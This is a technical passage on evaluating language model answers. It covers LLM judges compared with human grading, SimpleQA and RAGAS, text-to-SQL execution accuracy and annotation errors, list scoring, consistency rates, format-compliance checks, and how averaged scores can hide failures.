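Epoch AI avoids the problem on its *SimpleQA Verified* page by discouraging abstention. It reports plain accuracy, and since 27 August 2026 it has instructed models with each question to give a best guess because wrong answers carry no penalty. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Among the models Epoch AI retested, the average abstention rate fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores measure recall more cleanly, but they no longer show whether a model declines questions it would get wrong.

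### Judges compared with people

Wei and colleagues read 300 answers graded by SimpleQA's language model judge, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grade given to two of them. They describe this as an informal check.

A second check gives a worse figure for rejections. A person answered 1,000 of the questions, which were designed to be easy to grade, and the judge marked 56 of the answers incorrect. The researchers examined all 56 and found that 15 were correct. That is over a quarter of the judge's rejections, but only about 1.6% of the correct answers if the 944 accepted ones were all correct.

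The same prompt can fail badly with another model. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, had five open reasoning models answer questions from TriviaQA, then used the same models as judges with the SimpleQA prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge marked correct.

| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
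|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5 | 56.4 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 18.2 | 41.3 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 47.6 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 17.7 | 39.6 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 93.9 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 93.1 | 87.5 |

The share of Qwen3-32B's answers marked correct ranged from 3.1% to 93.9%, depending on which model judged them. People checked 100 verdicts from each of the two judges at the extremes. The strictest judge, Qwen3-32B itself, had rejected 43 of 51 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The most lenient, R1-Llama-8B, had accepted all 30 correct answers, but also 64 of 70 wrong ones.

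Jo and colleagues call this model bias. The extreme judges may instead have failed to process their input, since the answers came with long passages of reasoning. xVerify, a model trained to compare answers with references, marked every answer from four of the five models wrong, which looks more like a malfunction than strict marking. The other three judges in the table agreed with one another to within two percentage points, but nobody compared them with human graders. Larger judges were not necessarily more reliable, because the largest was one of the two that failed.

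As a remedy, Jo and colleagues tried making the answers easier to grade. They give the model its own reasoning again, followed by "Answer:", so that it produces a short final answer. A program then compares this answer with TriviaQA's long lists of accepted aliases. In a sample of 100, string matching on these short answers accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10 of 75 correct ones. The method requires one more model call per question and a good list of aliases.

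### Scientific answers with inserted text

Some researchers test judges without human labels by deliberately damaging good answers and checking whether the scores fall. *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) did this with answers to research questions. Four open models wrote the answers from abstracts of relevant papers, and the same four models graded them from 1 to 5 on nine rubrics, without a reference answer. The correctness rubric covered whether the answer represented the abstracts correctly. To lower correctness, the researchers added sentences from a related answer or, in an extreme version, unrelated sports news.

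Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest judge, still gave answers containing sports news an average correctness score above 4. Training it on grades for undamaged answers made it even more lenient, and further training on only damaged answers then made it too harsh. When the further training included both kinds, it gave fairly high scores to undamaged answers, about 3 to subtly damaged ones and about 1 to extremely damaged ones.

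Those scores closely match the training targets, which were 1 for extreme damage and at most 3 for subtle damage. The test also used the same kinds of damage as training. The sports news was irrelevant to the question but not necessarily false. The result therefore shows that a small model can learn to detect inserted text, but not that it would detect a wrong year in an otherwise sound answer.

### RAGAS and five levels of error

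Gharsallah and colleagues made the errors factual and increased them in steps. They started with 100 reference answers from Natural Questions, each between 250 and 700 characters long, and made five versions of each:

1. A language model paraphrases the reference to produce A0, which should still be correct.
2. A parser marks phrases that carry facts, such as dates and quantities, and skips any that share a content word with the question.
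3. A language model ranks the marked phrases by importance, and the program keeps roughly the top 80%.
4. The program divides these phrases into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important facts.
5. A language model replaces the first group with plausible but wrong details to produce A1, then also the second group to produce A2, and so on up to A4.

A good score should fall at every step. To check the automatically altered answers, an expert wrote altered answers for 20 questions, and two evaluators compared the two sets without knowing which was which. They usually found no clear difference, which supports the quality of the automatic alterations. But people didn't grade the 500 answers, so the study can't show how closely any method matches human scores.

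The study compares judges with *factual correctness*, a score from the software package RAGAS. A language model splits both the candidate and the reference into claims and checks each set against the other text:

precision = candidate claims that the reference supports / all candidate claims

recall = reference claims that the candidate supports / all reference claims

F1 combines the two. If the Curie reference contains two claims, the birthplace and the date, the four candidates score the same as on F1@K with a target of two facts, including 0.80 for ADDED CLAIM. Adding a true statement about her prizes would lower the score just as much, because the reference doesn't mention them. The calculation also doesn't use the question, so the correct answer about the base of the leaves would have lower recall because it doesn't describe the tip.

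The table shows how closely each method's scores followed the level of error. The published correlations are negative because scores fall as errors increase, so their signs are reversed in the table. "Split and NLI" works like RAGAS, except that a small entailment model checks the claims.

| Method | Language model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with reference and rubric | Prometheus 2, 7B | 0.62 | 0.70 |
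| Judge with reference and rubric | Phi-4, 14B | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Judge with reference and rubric | Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Split and NLI | Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Split and NLI | Gemma 3, 12B | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The fairest comparison is between the two rows for Llama 3.3, which use the same language model, and splitting the answer into claims clearly did better. Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade by rubric, had the weakest correlations of the six judges in the study.

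The test suits methods that count claims. Each level changes another batch of facts, and RAGAS measures roughly what share of the facts is still right. A judge with only five possible scores can give the lowest one before all the errors have been added. The alterations may also leave the answer to the question intact. For example, one question asks from whom the United States won its independence. Versions A1 to A3 give wrong dates but still mention British rule, and only A4 changes it to Spanish rule. Someone checking only whether the question was answered correctly would accept A1 to A3.

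The experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper and used open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters as judges, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. They also test only one kind of robustness. Gharsallah and colleagues cite evidence that adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" can raise scores from AlignScore and MiniCheck, while prompted language models are comparatively resistant.

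### Errors in the reference

A model that grades against a reference answer will repeat any mistakes in it. In the check of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 28 of the human's answers were rejected because of problems with the question or the reference answer, so Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, for example about whether a distance was by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagreed or there was more than one correct answer.

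Haas and colleagues found far more problems in a harder set of questions. They compared sources for 1,218 questions, corrected some reference answers and removed 145 questions (12%) that were ambiguous or had conflicting answers. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0 to 56.5. The share removed was probably high because they had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. A question with a wrong reference answer is likely to pass this filter, since a model that answers it correctly will be marked wrong.

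SimpleQA's original rule required a numerical answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. The new references include an accepted range, usually about 1% either side for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, but small counts must match exactly. This change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by another 1.9 points, to 58.4.

Part of that gain comes from a more lenient definition of "correct". For example, one question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, but the judge now accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so an answer that is off by 100,000 would get full credit.

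### Long answers, hedging and a model's own style

Judges can grade detailed answers too generously. Kamalloo and colleagues found that InstructGPT accepted many of its own unsupported claims. To find answers that are hard for a judge to grade, Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times at a high randomness setting and read those with the least consistent grades. These were typically correct answers with extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information doesn't exist, and polite refusals that don't clearly say the model doesn't know.

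The revised prompt therefore considers only the part of a response that directly answers the question. A response that mentions several possibilities without settling on one is graded "not attempted", whereas an example in the original prompt graded such a list of guesses as incorrect. Haas and colleagues show individual grades that improved under the new rules for numbers, but they don't report how often grades from the old and new prompts match people's grades, so the effect of the rules about hedging and extra information is unknown.

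Judges may also give higher scores to answers that resemble their own. D'Souza and colleagues found no sign of this, because all four judges gave Qwen's answers the highest average scores. They attribute those scores to Qwen being the largest model, but Mistral Large, another of the four, was larger. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show whether Qwen's answers were better or just written in a style that all four judges score highly.

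The results of Jo and colleagues are also inconclusive. R1-Llama-8B ranked its own answers second of five, while every other judge in the table ranked them last. But it accepted nearly everything, so its ranking is weak evidence. Qwen3-14B ranked its own answers first, and so did every other Qwen judge.

A common precaution is to use judges from different companies. *Thomson* reports that its version of FACTS Grounding combines the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the final score is an average, a judge that overrates its own company's model by 6 points raises that model's score by only 2. Averaging does not reduce a preference that all three judges share.

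### When the prompt or the judge changes

In tests by Jacovi and colleagues, changing only the prompt made GPT-4o a far stricter judge, so reusing a published prompt makes results easier to compare. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test of how well models search for recent news, grades answers with the SimpleQA prompt. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* uses the same prompt, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

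Papers that reuse a grading prompt also reuse its mistakes. One example in the SimpleQA prompt accepts "1.75" as a person's height when the reference is "1.73 m", because the question already specifies metres. This contradicts the prompt's own rule about the last significant figure, yet both later papers kept the example. The uncertainty study also counts a question as "not attempted" whenever the judge fails to return a valid grade, so a judge error can be mistaken for the model declining to answer.

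A new version of the judge can change the scores even if the prompt stays the same. Haas and colleagues used one dated version of GPT-4.1 to grade both SimpleQA and their revised set, so a change of judge can't explain the differences they report between the two. Published scores for the same model can still vary slightly. Their paper reports 55.3% accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% three months later, alongside 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That difference of 0.8 points is eight questions, which could reverse the order of two models with close scores, though it is far too small to affect the comparison between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

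In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) made the grading of several tests more robust. Scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. Two months later, version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores although the models hadn't changed. Epoch AI retired its old SimpleQA Verified scores when it introduced the instruction to guess, so its table doesn't mix results from the two procedures. When only the judge changes, researchers who have kept the models' answers can instead grade them again with the new judge.

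## How are logic, format and structured queries checked?

In *text-to-SQL* tasks, a model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The test set supplies a reference query for each question, so a program can run both queries and compare the results, whereas a language model judge has to estimate whether two answers match.

Changing one symbol in a query can change what it returns. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, give the example of "at least 34" and "greater than 34". The table applies these two conditions to an invented database of three people: Ann (33), Ben (34) and Cleo (35). Token F1 uses the SQuAD normalisation.

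| Query | Token F1 | People returned |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: `SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34` | 1.00 | Ben, Cleo |
| `SELECT name FROM people WHERE age > 34` | 1.00 | Cleo |
| `SELECT p.name FROM people AS p WHERE NOT (p.age <= 33)` | 0.47 | Ben, Cleo |

The SQuAD script deletes ">" and "=" as punctuation, so the wrong query becomes identical to the reference and passes exact match. The last query is correct for whole-number ages, but it shares only four words with the reference. Comparing the raw text would catch the wrong symbol but still reject the last query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) notes that such a comparison also rejects queries that list the same conditions in a different order.

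### Execution accuracy

*Execution accuracy* compares what the queries return. For a candidate query P, a reference query Q and a test database D:

EX = 1 if P and Q return the same rows from D, and 0 otherwise

A system's score is its average over all questions. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *SpotIt* that BIRD, a widely used test set, compares the rows as sets by default. This ignores duplicates and row order, so it can't detect when a query fails to sort its results.

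Two different queries can also return the same rows by chance. If Ben were not in the invented database, "at least 34" and "greater than 34" would both return only Cleo. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes a query that omits the condition "salary above 50,000" but passes because every relevant employee in the test data earns more than that. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) warns that two very different queries can both return nothing, which also counts as a match.

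False rejections are a growing problem because some databases now let a query include a prompt for a language model. *The Stochastic Shift* (Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to count a film's positive reviews. The reference query found 9 and a correct candidate found 11, including the same 9, because their prompts were worded slightly differently. Execution accuracy rejects the candidate because the counts differ. The published rates imply that execution accuracy accepted only 9 of 25 correct queries on one database system and 3 of 12 on another.

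Alrashed and colleagues instead separate each query's ordinary database conditions from its prompt, run the parts, and have a language model grade them. This method was correct on 35 of 36 queries for the first system and 14 of 15 for the second. The samples are small, but the improvement over execution accuracy is large.

### Testing on several databases

Running both queries on more databases makes a chance match less likely. No algorithm can decide for every pair of queries whether they would agree on all possible databases, so Zhong and colleagues look for a small set of databases that exposes likely errors:

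1. A program makes "neighbours" of the reference query by changing one thing at a time, such as replacing ">=" with ">" or dropping a condition. There were 94 neighbours per query on average.
2. It generates 1,000 random databases, adding values from the reference query and close variants, such as 34 and 35.
3. It keeps a database only if the database separates the reference from a neighbour that the databases already kept had missed.

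A candidate query must return the same result as the reference query on every database kept. With a single database, 5% of the neighbour queries could not be told apart from the reference, compared with less than 1% when all 1,000 databases were used. Some of the remaining neighbours were equivalent to the reference, so no database could have separated them.

Klopfenstein and colleagues' program, SpotIt, turns the two queries into logical constraints and uses a solver to look for a database, with at most five rows per table, on which the results differ. It then runs both queries on that database to confirm the difference. Across ten systems on BIRD, this stricter test lowered accuracy by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the leading system fell to third place.

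In *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026), a language model generates the extra database from the question and the original database's structure, without seeing the reference query. A candidate query must then return the same result as the reference query on both databases. Adding the second database lowered GPT-5.4's score from 40.0% to 25.9% on 135 difficult questions from Spider 2.0. However, the reference query sometimes returns nothing on the generated data, which makes the second test less informative.

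### Wrong reference queries

All these tests depend on a correct reference query. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the leading system's queries that had passed on BIRD's database but failed their stricter test. The system's query was wrong in only 26% of these cases. The question was ambiguous in another 10%, and in most of the rest the reference was wrong. If the sample is typical, the system's own errors account for about 3 points of its 12.5-point drop.

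*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports annotation errors in 52.8% of the examples in a subset of BIRD and 62.8% of the 121 examples checked from a version of Spider 2.0. One question is about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten. Another reference query swaps latitude and longitude.

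To measure the effect of errors in the benchmark, researchers corrected 100 BIRD examples and retested 16 systems. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first. The rankings before and after the corrections had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32. Testing on more databases would not have fixed this, because when the reference query is wrong, a stricter comparison only makes a correct query less likely to pass by chance.

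### Checking a knowledge-graph query against its question

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as links between things, such as "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw". Its query language, like SQL, is hard for most people to read. Schwabe and colleagues trained a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder to check whether such a query has the same meaning as an English question. Neither model needs a reference query or a reference result.

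An English version of a query can reverse the relation between two things without changing any names. In one example, the query retrieves a body of water that has the Los Angeles River as a tributary, but GPT-4o's English version describes a tributary of the Los Angeles River. Schwabe and colleagues checked 300 queries by hand, each with wordings from four language models and from the original dataset. On average, the bi-encoder was right 82% of the time and the cross-encoder 85%.

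The cross-encoder also helped to clean the dataset, in which people had written the questions and only 60% were correct. Keeping only the pairs that scored at least 0.6 raised this to 81%, but left 43% of the pairs. This implies that the filter removed about 95 of the 120 wrong questions and about 75 of the 180 correct ones. One correct question scored 0.04 because it described things instead of using the names in the query. Such a filter is therefore better suited to selecting training data, where losing good examples matters less, than to grading a model's answers.

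### Scoring lists

Some questions, like many database queries, have a set of correct answers. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) uses the example of the teams that Lionel Messi has played for. Precision and recall then count whole items instead of words:

P = correct items given / all items given

R = correct items given / all items in the reference

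Suppose the reference lists Barcelona, Paris Saint-Germain, Inter Miami and Argentina, and a model answers "Barcelona, Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid". Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57.

Before a program can count the correct items in a list, it has to match them to the reference. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) uses word overlap to pair each item in the answer with at most one in the reference, and a language model then grades each pair. Any unpaired item in the answer counts as wrong, so a model can't get credit twice by listing both "New England Patriots" and "NE Patriots". On 571 answers, the resulting F1 scores correlated at 0.965 with scores based on human grading.

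When order matters, the program pairs items by position instead. An answer that omits only the first item then scores zero, because every later item is in the wrong place.

An incomplete reference causes false rejections. Messi also played for the youth side of Newell's Old Boys, so an answer that includes that club could lose precision if the reference omits it. To address this, *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) adds any correct new items to the reference. All systems then need to be scored again, because the longer list can lower the recall of those tested earlier.

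*Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) also reports an all-or-nothing version of recall, which gives credit only if the answer includes every reference item. This measure ignores extra items, so an answer that listed all of Messi's clubs and several he never played for would still get full marks.

### Four kinds of logical inconsistency

A model's answers can contradict one another, and finding such contradictions doesn't require a reference answer. These invented examples show four kinds:

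| Where the conflict occurs | Example |
|---|---|
| Within one answer | "Marie Curie was born in 1867 and was 50 when she won her first Nobel Prize in 1903." |
| Between paraphrases of a question | "When was Curie born?" gets 1867, but "What is Curie's year of birth?" gets 1876. |
| Between a statement and its negation | The model accepts both "Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Curie was not born in Warsaw". |
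| Between premises and their consequence | The model accepts that Curie was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw is in Poland, but denies that she was born in what is now Poland. |

A program can compare yes-or-no answers directly. Finding contradictions in free text requires an entailment model or a judge, and mistakes by either affect the result.

If a model gives probabilities, consistency means following the rules of probability. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. If A and B together entail C, then:

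P(C) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1

A model that gives the two premises about Warsaw probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95 must therefore give the conclusion at least 0.85.

An *inconsistency rate* summarises the results over many groups of related questions:

inconsistency rate = groups with at least one contradiction / all groups tested

This rate depends on group size. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time and any other answer contradicts it. With two paraphrases per question, about 10% of groups contain a contradiction. With five, about 23% do, although the model hasn't changed. Counting pairs instead of groups avoids this problem, but pair rates and group rates aren't comparable. If four of five paraphrases get 1867 and one gets 1876, the group is inconsistent, but only 4 of its 10 pairs conflict.

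### A consistent model can be wrong

A model can have an inconsistency rate of 0 even when all its answers are wrong. For example, it might give 1876 as Curie's birth year for every paraphrase of the question, label "Curie was born in 1876" true and "Curie was not born in 1876" false, and answer that she turned 30 in 1906.

A contradiction, however, proves that at least one answer is wrong. For statements paired with their negations, let c be the share of pairs on which the model contradicts itself and w the share on which it is consistent but wrong. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong verdict, and each consistently wrong pair contains two, so:

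accuracy = 1 − w − c/2

If a model contradicts itself on 20% of pairs, its accuracy is at most 90%. It could be much lower, because the model can also be wrong about both statements in a pair without contradicting itself, and measuring how often this happens requires knowing which statements are true.

### The 2025 study of negated text

*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) tests whether models change their verdict when a statement is negated. The team took texts that other researchers had labelled as hallucinated or faithful and had GPT-4o add a single "not" to each, which should flip the label. Automatic checks removed most of the results, and the team then read the remaining 1,950 examples and corrected a few.

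Four small open models then judged whether each text contained a hallucination. Three parts of the dataset had equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful texts, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy before and after negation.

| Model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.3% → 49.5% | 61.5% → 49.8% | 47.5% → 46.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.5% → 55.3% | 78.3% → 45.0% | 66.0% → 51.8% |
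| Mistral 7B | 59.0% → 52.0% | 70.5% → 51.0% | 59.5% → 51.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.3% → 27.8% | 74.3% → 51.5% | 56.3% → 46.8% |

After negation, no model did much better than guessing. Most errors went in one direction. Across these three parts, Mistral recognised 578 of the 600 false negated texts but only 39 of the 600 true ones, so it called almost everything a hallucination. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not consistently improve the results.

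The study reports accuracy instead of an inconsistency rate, but the accuracies put bounds on that rate. Each text and its negated version have opposite labels, so a model that gives both the same verdict is inconsistent and is right about exactly one. Llama 3's accuracy on question answering fell by 21 points, so its inconsistency rate on those pairs must be at least 21%, and could be as high as 68%.

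These models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. The test also measures how models judge text they are given, so it doesn't show how often their own answers conflict. The results are still a reason to test a small model on negated answers, which similarity scores also handle poorly, before using it as a judge.

### Length, format, units and exclusions

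A program can check many instructions without using a judge. IFEval, a 2023 test set from Zhou, Lu and colleagues, made this approach common. Its roughly 500 prompts contain instructions such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or an answer in JSON, a standard data format. These checks cover only part of what a request may require:

| Instruction | What a program can check | What needs judgement or outside facts |
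|---|---|---|
| Use at most 50 words | The number of words | Whether the answer leaves out something important |
| Write the date in the form 1867-11-07 | The pattern, and whether the date exists | Whether it is the right date |
| Give the height in metres | The unit, and a conversion from centimetres | Whether a rounded value is precise enough |
| Fill in the fields "name" and "birthplace" | Whether both fields are present and filled | Whether "Physics" is a birthplace |
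| Do not mention Pierre Curie | Whether his name appears | Whether "her husband" breaks the rule |

IFEval reports both strict and loose scores. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also checks versions without the first line, the last line or asterisks used for formatting, and accepts the response if any version passes. If a model writes "Here is the date:" and puts 1867-11-07 on the next line, a check for the date alone fails under strict scoring but passes under loose scoring. The loose result is reasonable if a person will read the answer, but wrong if the user asked for no other text.

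Some tests include format instructions but don't score whether answers follow them. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 900 research questions, many with lists as answers. One prompt asks for a comma-separated list of countries with no additional text, but the score depends only on which countries the agent names.

That test also shows why exclusions can be hard to check. One of its questions is which botanists in a collection of papers never held a particular professorship. GPT-5 Pro found the names in the collection but failed to remove those of botanists who had held the post. A program can search for a forbidden word, but it would need information about each botanist's career to apply this exclusion.

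ListQA scores format separately from facts. Its format check requires at least three items and the right kind of list, either plain or with details under each item. GPT-5.4 scored 87.2 for format and 36.5 for facts. On questions that needed a plain list, the small model Ministral 3 3B scored 76.3 for format but 5.1 for facts.

An average format score can also hide large differences between question types. Qwen 3 Next scored 39.1 overall, but 85.1 on questions that needed details under each item and 7.8 on those that needed a plain list. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that many models add details by default, whether or not the question needs them.

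Poor formatting may also lower the factual score, because the program has to split the answer into items before it can grade the facts. To check the facts separately from the formatting, the researchers also search the unformatted text for each reference item. That search ignores layout, but it misses correct items with different wording.

### Averages and pass-or-fail requirements

Truth, consistency and compliance are sometimes combined into one average, which can hide a serious failure. Suppose a user asks for Curie's date of birth alone, in the form 1867-11-07, and a test gives each property a score of 0 or 1:

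| Answer | True | Consistent | Compliant | Average | Meets all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1867-11-07 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1876-11-07 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | No |
| 7 November 1867 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | No |

A false date and a true date in the wrong format get the same average score, and both would pass a cut-off of 0.6.

With k equally weighted requirements, an answer that fails only one has an average of 1 − 1/k, which is about 0.67 for three requirements and 0.90 for ten. A cut-off high enough to reject that answer accepts only answers that pass every requirement. Adding easy requirements therefore raises the average of a false answer.

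Averages can also change which system looks better. In ListQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Qwen 3.5 122B on facts, 25.3 to 18.9, but Qwen beat Claude on format, 82.2 to 49.2. Averaging the two scores would put Qwen ahead, 50.6 to 37.3.

Separate percentages for truth and compliance don't show how many answers are both true and compliant. If 80% of a system's answers are true and 80% follow the instructions, the share that meets both criteria could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. To find the exact share, researchers have to check both criteria on each answer, as Libovický and colleagues did for CUS-QA.

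The same problem affects averages within a single property. Gupta and colleagues report both the average F1 and the share of answers that are *fully correct*, with every required item and nothing false added. These are four of their results:

| System | Average F1 | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 81.9 | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 Pro, high reasoning | 79.0 | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.9 | 56.6% |
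| GPT-5, high reasoning | 73.2 | 59.4% |

A third of the leading agent's answers contain an error or omission, although its F1 of 81.9 could suggest that only about one in five do. Gemini 3 Pro has a higher F1 than GPT-5 but fewer fully correct answers, though the difference in fully correct answers is small enough to be due to chance.

Pass-or-fail scoring gives a list with one missing item the same score as a list with nothing right, so it hides progress on hard questions. Errors in the checks also add up. If an answer must pass five checks, and each independently fails 3% of good answers by mistake, about 14% of good answers will fail at least one.

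Which requirements should be pass-or-fail depends on who or what will use the answer. A program that expects dates in the form 1867-11-07 may be unable to read "7 November 1867". A person could easily read either format, but a wrong year would be a problem for both the person and the program.
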